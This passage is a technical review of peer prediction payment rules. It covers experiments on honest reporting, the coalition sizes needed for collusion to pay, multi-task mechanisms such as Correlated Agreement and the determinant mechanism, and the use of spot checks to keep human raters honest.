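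### Why removing the bad equilibria did not produce honesty

A player who is unsure what the others are doing has to gain something by being honest, and in treatment 3 such a player often didn't. The table is hard to read, and more than half of the players used a strategy close to tossing a coin. When the other three choose at random, both claims pay an average of 0.81, so a player earns no more by being honest.

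Treatment 4 gave players only a weak incentive to report truthfully. If the other players are honest, a player with gummy bears expects 0.39 from telling the truth and 0.37 from claiming M&M's. Since the bonus was an average over rounds, someone who always claimed M&M's in an honest group would lose about one cent over the whole game. If one of the other players always claims M&M's, a player with gummy bears expects more from claiming them too (0.59) than from telling the truth (0.51). By the end, 26% of players always claimed M&M's, and average pay was higher than in an honest group.

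This weakness comes from the particular payments used, not from the method in general. Jurca and Faltings made honesty pay more than lying by a set margin, whereas Gao and colleagues required only that it pay no less, and they limited all payments to between 0.10 and 1.50. Treatment 4 is therefore good evidence that people avoid unanimity when it pays little, but it provides little evidence of how they would respond to anti-collusion payments that strongly reward honesty.

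### How far the result reaches

The experiment counts against the idea that people naturally settle on truthful reporting. The players were anonymous strangers who could not talk, which should have made collusion difficult. The story in the instructions removed some of the stigma of lying, but players who received flat pay read the same story and were mostly honest.

Gao and colleagues limit their warning to settings where honest reporting takes about as much effort as strategic reporting. Players in the game received their signal without having to work for it, so the experiment did not test whether peer payments get people to make an effort they might skip under a flat fee. Lehmann (2024) makes the same objection in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 payment methods, and adds that the set-up made the payments unusually easy to game.

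Repetition helped players coordinate, since only 8% of the games in treatment 1 began with everyone claiming M&M's. Repetition explains less about the lack of honesty, because only 16% of those players started out truthful. But they knew they would play many rounds with the same people, and repeated games can have equilibria that a single round does not. Gao and colleagues suggest recruiting a large pool of players and forming new groups every round.

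Group size also mattered, because a single player who always claims M&M's makes up half of another player's peers in a group of three but would barely change the odds in a group of 100. Still, larger groups might not have kept players honest in treatment 1. If a third of a large group always claims M&M's and the rest are honest, a player with gummy bears should expect an M&M's claim 56% of the time, which is enough to make lying the better choice.

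The effect of feedback is harder to isolate because players in the control group differed from the others in three ways: they received a flat fee, played alone and saw no history. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the dishonesty came from the payments. A group with peer payments but no history would have helped separate these causes.

### Later experiments on truth-telling

Lehmann found few experiments that test whether peer payments make people more truthful. Many of them don't explain the payment rule and instead ask participants to trust that honest answers will earn the most, which Lehmann calls the "intimidation method". Such studies test the effect of telling participants this, and a participant who doesn't know the rule has little chance of gaming it.

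Most of these studies use the Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004. It asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, and rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. In experiments by Weaver and Prelec in 2013, people said which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. They claimed to recognise fewer invented names when told that honest answers would earn more. In one version, participants weren't told this and saw only their running score, but they still claimed fewer invented names as the survey went on. Feedback seems to have made these participants more accurate, whereas it helped players in the candy game coordinate, possibly because the survey participants saw their own scores but not what others had answered.

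A larger recent test found the opposite. In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) asked 877 people how far they agreed with ten statements, most of them socially undesirable, such as that some groups of people are inferior to others. They expected more agreement under the truth serum, but on a scale from 10 to 50, the average was 25.0 under ordinary pay and about 23 in the two truth serum groups. Participants may have tried harder to look good because they knew someone would score their answers. The researchers may also have misjudged which answers people find embarrassing. Neither this study nor the earlier ones can show how people respond to a payment rule they understand. The bonus also went only to the top-scoring half of each group, and Lehmann argues that rewarding only top scorers distorts the incentives of the original rule.

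In *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) explained their payments in full. Someone who answers "yes" earns the share of people who say "yes" minus the share expected beforehand, and someone who answers "no" earns the reverse. If everybody gives the same answer, nobody is paid.

In their first experiment, participants had to work for their signal, as Gao and colleagues had recommended. The 210 participants guessed which of two boxes of coloured balls was the real one, and could draw a ball from it if they first counted the zeros in a grid of numbers. Compared with a flat fee, peer payments raised the share of tasks in which people did the counting by 14 to 16 percentage points. Paying for correct guesses, which is possible only when the organiser knows the truth, raised it by 23 points. Those who drew a ball usually gave the answer it supported,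 even under the flat fee, so the payments helped mainly by getting people to draw one.

The second experiment asked students in the UK whether they had recently been in situations that broke Covid-19 guidance, such as standing too close to someone in a queue. The previous week's answers set the expected share. When asked whether a situation had happened "at least once", students were about 10 percentage points more likely to admit to it with peer payments in the first week and 8 or 9 points more likely in the second. The "at least twice" versions showed no such clear difference.

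Baillon and colleagues interpreted the increase as greater honesty, but they could not check the answers. Someone who expected the payments to lead others to admit more could also profit by answering "true", regardless of what she had done. The second week's results count somewhat against this explanation, because by then the expected share already came from people who had received peer payments.

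Participants in these experiments had little chance to collude, since they did not see one another's answers between questions. The payments would not stop a group that could organise itself. The group could evade the rule against unanimity by compensating one member for dissenting, just as it could with the fine that Kong and colleagues proposed.

Experiments on related methods have also had some success. In the 2025 version of the review, Lehmann cites work by Atanasov and colleagues, who scored forecasts of unlikely events against a combination of other people's forecasts. Scoring them this way made the forecasts more accurate than unpaid ones, and about as accurate as forecasts scored against the real outcome. Lehmann still considers the overall evidence too weak to recommend using any of these methods in practice yet. One experiment the review proposes would test collusion directly by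 giving groups a question, a payment rule and a chance to agree on their answers, then observing whether they find it easier to collude or to tell the truth.

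## How large a coalition must be before lying pays

A group that agrees on its answers in advance profits only if it has enough members. In the h/l example, a rater earns 0.627 on average if everyone is honest. A rater who always says h earns 0.92 when paired with a peer who does the same, but only 0.52 on average when paired with an honest peer. Jurca and Faltings designed payments to withstand a coalition of a chosen size. Han, Tao, Schoenebeck and Xia instead keep the payments of ordinary peer prediction and calculate how many colluders are needed to profit.

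### Two tests for a plan

In a strong equilibrium, no group of any size can gain by changing its behaviour together. Honest reporting is not a strong equilibrium in peer prediction because the whole crowd earns more by always reporting h. Han and Tao consider groups of at most k raters because, they argue, people usually collude only with friends and others they trust.

Honest reporting is an ex-ante k-strong equilibrium if no group of k or fewer raters has a joint plan that pays at least one member more than honesty would and no member less. The definition assumes that members judge the plan before they see the item, by their average pay, and that everyone outside the group reports honestly.

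In the interim version, a member rejects the plan if it would lower her expected pay after any signal she might see. Han and Tao see this as the attitude of cautious raters. A plan that passes this test also passes the ex-ante one, so the interim threshold is never lower than the ex-ante threshold. For a group of one, both versions are the same as the ordinary truthful equilibrium.

### The ex-ante threshold

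Suppose k of n raters agree to always say h. Each member's pay is an average over her n − k honest peers and k − 1 fellow colluders.

Against an honest peer, she loses 0.107 compared with honesty. The loss comes entirely from the one time in three when she sees l, because saying h then costs her 0.32. Against a fellow colluder, she gains 0.293. The plan therefore pays if

0.293 × (k − 1) > 0.107 × (n − k)

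Without rounding, this means k − 1 > (4/15) × (n − 1). With 100 raters, k has to be more than 27.4, so the coalition needs at least 28 members.

Han and Tao's own example says that 27 are enough, which contradicts their theorem. The theorem's formula gives the largest group that cannot profit, and the example treats that number as the smallest group that can. The average pay confirms that 27 members fall just short:

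| Members who always say h | Average pay | Pay after seeing h | Pay after seeing l |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None (all honest)** | 0.627 | 0.680 | 0.520 |
| **27** | 0.625 | 0.743 | 0.389 |
| **28** | 0.629 | 0.745 | 0.396 |
| **40** | 0.678 | 0.775 | 0.484 |
| **45** | 0.698 | 0.787 | 0.520 |

For 40 members, Han and Tao give an average of 0.682 instead of 0.678, apparently because they count 40 fellow colluders instead of 39.

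To state the general formula, let R(a, b) be the payment for reporting a when the peer reports b. Let Loss(l) be what a rater who has seen l expects to lose against an honest peer by saying h, and Loss(h) what a rater who has seen h expects to lose by saying l. The largest groups that cannot profit are

always h: ⌊(n − 1) × Loss(l) / (R(h,h) − R(h,l))⌋ + 1

always l: ⌊(n − 1) × Loss(h) / (R(l,l) − R(l,h))⌋ + 1

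where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Honesty is safe up to the smaller of the two numbers. If a denominator is zero or negative, that plan never pays, whatever the size of the group. In the example, both losses are 0.32 and the denominators are 1.2 and 0.4, so the limits are 27 and 80. Always saying l would need 81 members.

### The interim threshold

In a coalition of 40, a member who sees l expects 0.484, less than the 0.52 she would expect if everyone were honest. The plan therefore fails the interim test, although it pays well on average.

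After seeing l, a member loses 0.32 against each honest peer by saying h and gains 0.40 against each fellow colluder. She is no worse off if 0.40 × (k − 1) is at least 0.32 × (n − k), which takes 45 members out of 100. At that size, members who see l break even and members who see h gain. The general formulas are

always h: ⌈(n − 1) × Loss(l) / (q(l|l) × (R(h,h) − R(h,l)))⌉

always l: ⌈(n − 1) × Loss(h) / (q(h|h) × (R(l,l) − R(l,h)))⌉

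where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Again, the smaller number is the largest safe group.

The ex-ante threshold of 28 matters more for someone who labels hundreds of images, because she can accept a loss on some of them. The interim threshold is also less reassuring than it looks, because it compares the plan with a crowd in which everyone is honest, and a member who sees l cannot make the other members honest by leaving the plan. In a coalition of 40, she expects 0.484 if she says h as agreed and only 0.425 if she is the only member who tells the truth.

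In a coalition of 28, a member who sees l expects 0.396 from following the plan and 0.455 from secretly telling the truth. She has a reason to keep the agreement only if the coalition has at least 34 members. A coalition of 28 to 33 can therefore profit only if its members trust each other or can enforce the plan. Neither of Han and Tao's definitions requires members to want to keep their agreement.

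### How much the payment rule can help

Changing the scoring rule can change the threshold, but scaling up the payments doesn't. Under the logarithmic rule, the ex-ante threshold rises from 28 members to 29, and the interim threshold from 45 to 47. Han and Tao give 28 instead of 29, repeating the earlier error.

Han and Tao suggest choosing the rule with the highest threshold. In the example, the organiser can do better than the logarithmic rule by starting with the Brier payments, subtracting 0.12 whenever the peer says h and adding 0.28 whenever the peer says l. A rater can't influence these adjustments, so honesty is still her best reply. But the adjustments make it less profitable for a group to always say h, and a coalition now needs 41 members whichever constant answer it chooses.

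No other payments based on comparing raters in pairs can raise this number. If honesty is the best reply, Loss(l) and Loss(h) add up to 0.4 times the sum of the two denominators in the ex-ante formulas. So for at least one constant answer, the share of a member's peers who must collude for it to break even is 40% or less.

This 0.4 is q(h|h) − q(h|l), which is how much a rater's own signal changes the probability she gives to another rater seeing h. The limit is therefore lower when raters' signals are weakly related, as they might be on matters of taste. If the difference were 0.1, a coalition of 11 raters out of 100 could profit under any such rule.

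### Adding honest raters

The threshold is a share of the crowd, so a coalition needs more members in a larger crowd. In the example with Brier payments, it needs 268 out of 1,000 raters or 2,668 out of 10,000. A coalition of 28 in a crowd of 100 no longer profits from lying if three more honest raters join.

An organiser can therefore protect a task by recruiting more people, if the newcomers report honestly. This helps less if one party can easily open extra accounts. Against 100 honest raters, 38 accounts that always report h are enough to make lying profitable.

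### Why a more complicated plan does not help

Colluders could also randomise or give members different roles. Han and Tao prove that no such plan can beat the ex-ante threshold.

Two numbers describe each member's strategy: how often she says h after seeing l, and how often she says h after seeing h. Honesty is (0, 1), always saying h is (1, 1), always saying l is (0, 0) and reversing every signal is (1, 0). These are the corners of a square that contains every possible strategy.

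1. If members follow different strategies, let them all switch to the group's average strategy. Their average pay from honest peers stays the same, because it depends linearly on each member's strategy.
2. Their average pay from one another stays the same or rises. For example, if one of two colluders always says h and the other always says l, they average zero from each other. If both toss a coin, they average 0.40.
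3. When all members follow the same strategy, their pay is a convex function of the two numbers, meaning that its graph curves upwards. Its highest point over the square is therefore at a corner.
4. Reversing every signal never becomes profitable before one of the constant answers does. In the example, it never pays at all.

If neither constant answer is profitable, no plan can raise the group's average pay above what honesty earns. Side payments therefore can't help a group below the ex-ante threshold, because the group has no extra money to share.

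The interim proof is harder because pay after a particular signal is not convex. Han and Tao show that if a group below the threshold follows a common dishonest strategy, then for at least one of the two signals, the members who receive it lose. Giving members different strategies can offset this loss only by an amount that shrinks as the crowd grows, so the theorem holds only for large enough crowds. Their conditions require at least 107 raters in the example. With 100, a coalition of 45 can profit, but the proof doesn't rule out a smaller one with a more complicated plan.

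Both theorems assume two possible signals and a symmetric prior, under which every pair of raters is related in the same way. Friends with similar tastes or copies of one AI model may not fit this assumption. The theorems also assume that colluders plan before seeing the item and care about their own pay, which malicious raters do not.

### When colluders compare signals

If colluders can share what they saw, even two of them may profit. Suppose Ann sees h, Ben sees l, and they tell each other. They now have the same information, so they have the same forecast of what an honest rater will report. Under the Brier payments, h is the better report if they forecast more than a 60% chance of h, and l is better if they forecast less. So if both report honestly, one of them is giving the worse report.

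Suppose Ann and Ben put the chance of h at 57%, so both report l. In a crowd of 100, Ann expects to earn 0.057 more than she would by reporting h. Ben would have reported l anyway, but he earns about 0.004 more because Ann now agrees with him.

Han and Tao prove that a group of any fixed size, from two members up, can gain by lying if the crowd is large enough and each report pays more when the peer agrees. As the crowd grows, the mechanism scores members mostly against honest outsiders, so their expected pay depends mostly on the forecast they now share. Members whose signals pointed the other way gain by switching their reports to match it, and everyone in the group gains from agreeing.

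This is less harmful than a crowd that always says h, because Ann and Ben still use what they saw. But the organiser gets their shared best guess twice and may mistake it for two independent observations.

Han and Tao suggest random task assignment and short deadlines, which give colluders little opportunity to talk. These measures don't stop someone who owns several sybil accounts from combining the observations from all of them, so the threshold of 28 doesn't apply to an owner who does this.

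### Simulations of crowds that adapt

Before Han and Tao's theorems, researchers studied coalition size mainly through simulation. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes (2016) used three million peer assessments from the online learning platform edX to examine what happens when students coordinate on signals that contain little information. Han and Tao credit them with showing that collusion pays only when the coalition is above a minimum size. Shnayder and Parkes also found that careful work earned little extra under any of the payment rules they tested, because students often disagreed with each other.

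Raters can also end up giving the same answer without forming a coalition, if each gradually adopts whatever seems to pay best. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes modelled this process in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*. In replicator dynamics, a strategy spreads when it earns more than the population average and declines when it earns less. They measured how robust honesty is by its basin of attraction, the set of starting populations from which everyone eventually becomes honest.

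The h/l example shows how this differs from Han and Tao's threshold. In a large population where some people always say h and the rest are honest, the first group earns more than the honest raters once it exceeds a third of the population, and its strategy spreads. A planned coalition needs only about 27%, because it compares its pay with what a fully honest crowd would earn. People who are learning compare strategies in the current crowd, where honest raters also earn a little more because others always say h.

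For always saying l, the difference is much larger and in the opposite direction. A coalition needs about 80% of the crowd to profit from always saying l, but the strategy starts to spread once more than a quarter of the population uses it. Raters who always say l reduce honest raters' pay so much that the honest raters earn less than they do, even though both groups earn less than they would in an honest crowd. A payment rule that withstands large coalitions can therefore still let lying spread from a much smaller share of the population.

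Shnayder and colleagues found this kind of instability in the rule that Miller and colleagues proposed and in a simpler rule that pays raters for agreeing. Under the simpler rule, populations that started at least half honest sometimes ended up giving the same answer every time.

The anti-collusion payments of Jurca and Faltings also did poorly. Unanimity isn't stable under these payments, but populations settled very close to it. In such a population, a group of four occasionally contains one dissenter, and the other three then earn a large payment.

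Multi-task mechanisms, which score raters on patterns across several items, generally did much better. The researchers tested several rules on models of 104 questions, built from 325,523 assessments in 17 online courses, with 100 random starting populations for each question. The two most robust rules were correlated agreement, which is a multi-task mechanism, and a rule that needed many raters per item. The researchers had only the students' reports, so they assumed these were close to what the students really thought.

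Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, simulated a class of 100 students who marked each other's assignments from 0 to 10. Between 10 and 90 of them already followed a dishonest strategy, and the researchers measured how many places one more student gained in the payment ranking by joining them.

Always giving a 10 became attractive once many others did so, under all but one of the rules in the main comparison. But under simple rules that reward students for being close to the average mark, a student gained by moving her marks towards the usual grade, almost regardless of how many others did the same. Collusion thresholds don't protect against this strategy, because a student can gain from it alone.

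The exception used a statistical model of each student's bias and reliability. Under this rule, switching to any of the dishonest strategies almost never improved a student's rank. Burrell and Schoenebeck also found that the rules that best identified accurate markers when everyone was honest tended to be the easiest to exploit.

### Raters who learn from their pay

Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, asked whether raters can learn to report honestly. In their model, two raters work on a long series of tasks, and each rater sees one of two signals on each task. She can report her signal truthfully, report the opposite, always report 1 or always report 0.

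Feng and colleagues prove that no payment rule that looks back over a fixed number of tasks can guarantee honesty if the only assumption about raters is that they have "no regret". This common assumption about learners means that in the long run they do about as well on average as they would have with the best single option. The raters can agree beforehand on a sequence of 1s and 0s that ignores their signals, and some such sequence always leaves both of them without regret.

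The result is better for raters who choose options according to how much each would have earned so far. Under a simple version of correlated agreement, a rater gains 1 point if her report matches her peer's on the current task and loses 1 point if it matches the peer's report on the previous task. If she always says 1, she loses any point she gains from the peer's current report on the next task, so her total stays between −1 and 1 however long she continues. A truthful rater can keep earning points as long as the peer's reports reflect the same tasks.

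Such learners eventually either both tell the truth or both reverse their signals. The payments are the same in either case, but an organiser who knows which signal is more common can tell which has happened.

Sergey Alexeev found a flaw in the original 2022 proof. A revised version adds the condition that raters must stop trying inferior options quickly enough as the best option pulls ahead. Without this condition, the proof still shows that the probability of choosing the common option approaches 100%, but raters might never stop occasionally choosing other options.

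The paper's simulations provide little extra support. According to the revision, the listed signal probabilities added up to 1.2, and the code used a distribution that violates the theorem's assumptions. The measure of convergence also counted pairs that had settled on the same constant answer. The proof covers only two raters, so it doesn't show what happens when a larger group learns together or when some of its members have already agreed to collude.

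## Scoring raters across several tasks

A crowd that always says h does well under ordinary peer prediction because the organiser looks at one item at a time, and on a single item careless agreement looks the same as honest agreement. With several items, the organiser can tell them apart, because honest raters agree more often about the same item than about two different ones, whereas raters who always say h agree equally often in both cases. Multi-task mechanisms pay raters according to the difference between these two rates of agreement.

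### Subtracting chance agreement

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed the first such mechanism in 2013, for questions with two possible answers. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) simplified the proof and extended the mechanism to questions with more than two.

Suppose Ann and Ben both rate item 1, Ann also rates item 2, and Ben also rates item 3. Ann earns one point if her report on item 1 matches Ben's. She loses one point if her report on item 2 matches his report on item 3. Item 1 is called the bonus task, and the other two are penalty tasks. Raters don't know in advance which role each item will have.

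In the h/l example, two honest raters both see h on the same item with probability 2/3 × 0.8 = 0.533, and both see l with probability 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.2. They therefore agree on the bonus task with probability 0.733. Their signals on different items are unrelated, so they match on the penalty tasks with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.556. An honest rater's average score is the difference, 0.178.

A constant answer averages zero, however many raters give it.

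For two positively correlated signals, raters earn more by both reporting honestly than by using any other pair of strategies the proof covers, except both reversing their signals, which earns the same. The organiser needs to know only that the correlation is positive, not the whole common prior.

### Correlated Agreement

Rewarding exact matches can fail when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose students grade essays from 1 to 5. If Ann thinks an essay deserves a 1, Ben is more likely than usual to give it a 1 or a 2. They can raise their pay by both reporting 1 whenever they think an essay deserves a 1 or a 2. Exact matching is safe if seeing one answer makes a peer less likely than usual to see each of the others. Shnayder and colleagues checked this condition on the 104 online-course questions behind their simulations and found that it held for about a third of the questions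 with three possible grades and for none with more.

Their solution, Correlated Agreement, treats two reports as a match if the signals behind them tend to occur together. For each pair of signals i and j, the organiser needs the sign of

Δ(i, j) = P(i, j) − P(i) × P(j)

Δ(i, j) is the probability that two raters see i and j on the same item, minus the probability that they see them on two different items. A pair of reports scores 1 if Δ is positive for that pair and 0 otherwise. As before, a rater's pay is her score on the bonus task minus her score on the penalty tasks. With two positively correlated signals, this is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

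The proof is short:

1. Ann's expected pay is the sum of Δ(i, j) over all the pairs of signals for which her and Ben's reports score 1.
2. The sum is largest when it includes every positive Δ and no negative one. Honest reporting achieves exactly this, so no other pair of strategies pays more.
3. If Ann gives the same report whatever she sees, the score no longer depends on her signal. For each of Ben's signals, the values of Δ add up to zero, so Ann's expected pay is zero.

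This property is called informed truthfulness, which means that no strategy scores higher than honesty and that reports that ignore the signals score strictly lower. It allows some harmless ties. For example, a rater who confuses "ape" and "monkey" loses nothing if both are correlated with the same answers. Grades formed such clusters in about half of the 104 questions.

An organiser who doesn't know the signs of Δ can estimate them from the reports, using one half of the items to set the scores for the other half. Raters could try to distort the estimate, but with enough items they can gain only a little by lying, because the true signs already give the highest possible pay.

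### The determinant mechanism

*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) presents a mechanism that doesn't estimate anything. With two possible answers, it needs only two raters and four items.

The organiser divides the items into two groups of two. For each group, the organiser counts how often Ann and Ben both said h, how often both said l, and how often they disagreed in each direction. These four counts form a table whose determinant is

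(both h) × (both l) − (Ann h, Ben l) × (Ann l, Ben h)

Ann's pay is the determinant for the first group multiplied by the determinant for the second. If Ann always says h, both products in each determinant contain a zero, so she earns nothing. In the h/l example, two honest raters have an expected determinant of 0.178 in each group and an expected payment of 0.178² = 0.032, which the organiser can scale up.

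A false strategy shrinks the determinant. If Ann reports h truthfully but tosses a coin whenever she sees l, she halves the expected determinant in each group and cuts her expected pay to a quarter. The factor is the same whatever strategy Ben uses, as long as he uses it on every item. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy when each rater uses one strategy for all items. Kong also proves informed truthfulness. For questions with C possible answers, the mechanism needs 2C items.

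### What the proofs assume about raters

These proofs assume that all the items look alike beforehand and that a rater uses the same strategy on each one, basing her report only on her signal for that item. Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021) note in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* that researchers usually justify this by having the organiser shuffle the items.

Showing raters the items in different random orders stops some plans. For example, if Ann and Ben agree to say h on their first item and l on their second, their patterns don't line up when their orders differ. For mechanisms such as Correlated Agreement, Shnayder and colleagues prove that a rater who changes her strategy from item to item earns the same on average as one who uses the average of those strategies throughout. The proof doesn't cover the determinant mechanism, because multiplying determinants makes its payments nonlinear.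 Kong therefore has to assume that each rater uses the same strategy on every item.

But shuffling only stops raters from coordinating on an item's position. They can still coordinate on something visible in the item itself.

### Colluders who share a label

Suppose colluders agree to run each item's description through a hash, a fixed calculation that turns any text or file into a number that looks random. They report h if the result is even and l if it is odd. They don't have to talk again or look at the item's quality, and each item gets the same label however the organiser shuffles the list.

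Two colluders always agree on the bonus task and agree half the time on the penalty tasks, so they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 with each other. Their labels are independent of an honest rater's signals, so they match her half the time on both kinds of task and score 0 with her.

Let α be the colluders' share of a large crowd. Each colluder then averages 0.5α. A member who went back to telling the truth would earn 0.178 with honest raters and nothing with colluders, or 0.178 × (1 − α) overall. She does better by staying if

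0.5α > 0.178 × (1 − α)

which means that α is above about 26%. For members to earn more than they would in a wholly honest crowd, 0.5α must exceed 0.178, which takes about 36%.

A member can also break the plan without returning to the truth. If the coalition makes up between 26% and 35% of the crowd, she does better by looking at the item and reporting h only if both her signal and the label are h. Members therefore have a reason to break the original plan unless the coalition exceeds about 35%, so for this plan the two conditions are almost the same.

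A milder plan works for a smaller coalition. Members use the hash to select one item in ten, report l on those items and tell the truth about the rest:

| Plan | Score with a colluder | Score with an honest rater | Share needed to beat an honest crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always say h** | 0 | 0 | Never profitable |
| **Follow the label on every item** | 0.50 | 0 | 36% |
| **Say l on one labelled item in ten** | 0.24 | 0.16 | 22% |

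Honest raters report h two thirds of the time, so they often match by chance and incur a large penalty. Colluders who add some coordinated reports of l agree more often on the bonus task and less often on the penalty tasks. The share a coalition needs falls towards 20% as it selects fewer items. It needs 27% under the Brier payments, where a constant answer is profitable but labels of this kind don't lower the threshold.

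The milder plan also does less harm and brings in less money. A coalition of 30% earns 0.184 per member instead of 0.178, and nine tenths of its reports are honest.

The determinant mechanism is more vulnerable. A pair of colluders gets a determinant of 1 when the two items in a group have different labels, which happens half the time, and 0 otherwise. Both groups' determinants are 1 a quarter of the time, so two colluders average 0.25, nearly eight times the honest payment of 0.032. Members of a coalition that follows the label on every item average more than raters in an honest crowd once the coalition exceeds about 13% of raters. Kong's proof of dominance doesn't apply here, because the colluders use information that her model leaves out.

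### Cheap signals and what no mechanism can guarantee

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove a general result about signals that take little effort to observe, such as an essay's length or grammatical mistakes, or a restaurant's decor. Copies of one AI model may share such a signal without coordinating, if they make the same errors.

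The theorem covers mechanisms that need no knowledge of how signals are distributed and work for any group of at least three raters. Such a mechanism cannot guarantee that honestly reporting the intended signal is the best-paid equilibrium when raters also have a low-effort signal. If the intended signal takes effort to observe, there are always settings in which every rater prefers the equilibrium based on the low-effort signal.

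The argument swaps the two signals. Suppose a mechanism can elicit either of two kinds of information, A and B, and raters earn at least as much by reporting A. If A is an essay's quality and B its length, the organiser may get what she wants. But in another class, A could be the length and B the quality, and the organiser can't tell which class she is in because she sees only the reports. Students in the second class earn at least as much by reporting length, which also saves them the effort of reading.

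The theorem establishes only that such settings exist. Shnayder and colleagues show that Correlated Agreement is safe when the positive values of Δ add up to more for the intended signal than for any alternative. A signal that takes little effort to obtain may not reach that level if it is noisy or rarely varies. A hash label does, because everyone sees it without error and it makes all answers equally common. Under the exact-matching rule, it pays 0.5 with two possible answers and 0.8 with five, and Gao and colleagues show that noisy honest reports always pay less.

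### Spot checks

The other half of Gao and colleagues' paper, subtitled *Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse*, is about spot checks. An organiser can often get a few trusted evaluations, for example by asking a teaching assistant to mark some of the essays. Gao and colleagues compare two ways of using these evaluations. Both methods score a checked report against the trusted evaluation. For an unchecked report, the first method pays a fixed amount and the second uses peer prediction.

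They prove that making honesty a dominant strategy with fixed pay never takes more checks than making it the best-paid equilibrium with peer prediction. The result covers every peer prediction mechanism of this type that they know of, including Correlated Agreement. It holds even though peer prediction also extracts some information from the unchecked reports.

The h/l example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that looking at an item takes effort that a rater values at 0.02, and that the teaching assistant's signals are related to hers in the same way as another honest rater's. If the organiser scores checked reports with Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, a checked honest report earns 0.178 and a hash label earns nothing.

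With fixed pay for unchecked reports, a rater looks at the item if the probability of a check, p, is high enough:

0.178 × p > 0.02

This requires checking about 11% of reports. With peer prediction, an honest crowd earns 0.178 − 0.02 = 0.158 per report, whether or not the organiser checks it. A crowd that follows the label earns 0.5 on every unchecked report. Honesty pays more only if

0.158 > 0.5 × (1 − p)

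which requires checking at least 68%. Multiplying all the payments by ten reduces the first figure to about 1% but the second only to 65%, because the profit from following the label grows too.

Fixed pay works better because a rater's income depends only on her own report and the trusted one, so a coalition can't raise its pay by coordinating. Its members could still save effort if one of them looked at an item and told the others. Leyton-Brown and Wright had already used a system of this kind for peer grading in a large class, and they say it worked well over three years.

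The comparison disadvantages peer prediction by requiring honesty to be the best-paid equilibrium, even if raters would never find the label. If raters trust one another to be honest, peer prediction can motivate them without checks. The comparison also counts only checks and treats payments as free, which is reasonable for grades or points but not for money. Some questions, such as whether a person enjoyed a restaurant, have no trusted answer to check against.

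### Paying more for costly information

In *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) accept the criticism and get around it by assuming that raters who make more effort, or know more, can predict what less informed raters believe. In their example, most people who are asked which US state is closest to Africa guess Florida. Someone who knows that the answer is Maine also knows that most people will say Florida, and ordinary peer prediction gives her a reason to say it too.

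Their model of essay grading shows the same problem. The essays split evenly between good and bad, between two writing styles, and between long and short. Each student's impression is right 70% of the time for quality, 90% of the time for style and always for length. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, two students would each score an average of 0.08 if both reported quality, 0.32 if both reported style and 0.5 if both reported length.

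Kong and Schoenebeck therefore ask raters for the low-effort impressions as well. A student who has read the essay reports her view of its quality and can add what someone who only skimmed it would think. The organiser pays separately for each level of information, and more for the levels that take more effort. Raters earn this extra pay for agreeing about quality only to the extent that the low-effort impressions don't already explain their agreement.

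This works for low-effort signals that careful raters can recognise, such as length and grammar. One version works with few tasks if the organiser knows how much effort each kind of information takes, and another estimates this from the reports on many tasks. A secret hash breaks the assumption that careful raters can recognise the signal, because an honest student who can guess what a hasty reader would think of an essay still can't guess a label that colluders have agreed on privately.

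### Raters who look at all their tasks before answering

Raters may also depart from the assumed strategies without using a low-effort signal. A student who receives a batch of essays may avoid failing all of them, so her grade for one depends on what she thought of the others. *Multitask Peer Prediction With Task-dependent Strategies* (Zhang and Schoenebeck, 2023) shows that a rater can profit from such strategies under Correlated Agreement even if everyone else is honest.

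The weakness comes from the penalty tasks, because Ann may have rated the item on which Ben's report counts against her. Her signal for that item helps her predict his report, and she can adjust her other reports to make a penalty less likely. Zhang and Schoenebeck's fix uses two items instead of three. The organiser compares Ann's report on a shared item with Ben's report on the same item, and then with his report on an item she has not rated.

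With this change, honesty remains an equilibrium even when raters can base each report on everything they have seen. Another mechanism, matching agreement, also ensures that no joint plan of this kind scores higher than honesty. The change increases the number of tasks needed by at most a constant factor. But it doesn't stop a coalition with a shared label, whose members still agree on the shared item every time and on the other pair half the time. Zhang and Schoenebeck exclude this case by explicitly assuming that a rater's signal contains everything she knows about an item.

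Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, asks the same question about Kong's determinant mechanism. If all the other raters use one strategy for every item, honesty is still a best reply, even for a rater who considers all her signals together. If they don't, another strategy can pay more. In Frongillo's example, two raters always see the same signal, and h and l are equally likely. If both report h, l, h, l on the four items, whatever they see, each determinant is 1 and they are paid 1, compared with an average of 1/4 if both are honest.

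In the h/l example, where signals are noisier, raters would score 1 by following the fixed pattern and 0.032 by reporting honestly. To follow the pattern, the colluders must know which items belong to the same group. If the organiser gives each rater the items in a different order, the colluders have to identify them by their content, as the hash coalition does.

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) looks for mechanisms under which honesty gives a rater the best chance of reaching any given score, as well as the highest average score. This matters when raters get a bonus for passing a threshold. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) adapts Correlated Agreement for participants who train a shared AI model on their own data. It keeps the bonus and penalty tasks but doesn't require the organiser to know the correlations.

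*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) shows that, with a fixed number of tasks, if one rater has more possible answers than the other, no mechanism can make honesty a dominant strategy and give both raters meaningful expected payments. The theorem considers only raters who treat every task alike, but allowing more complicated strategies would not make such a mechanism possible.

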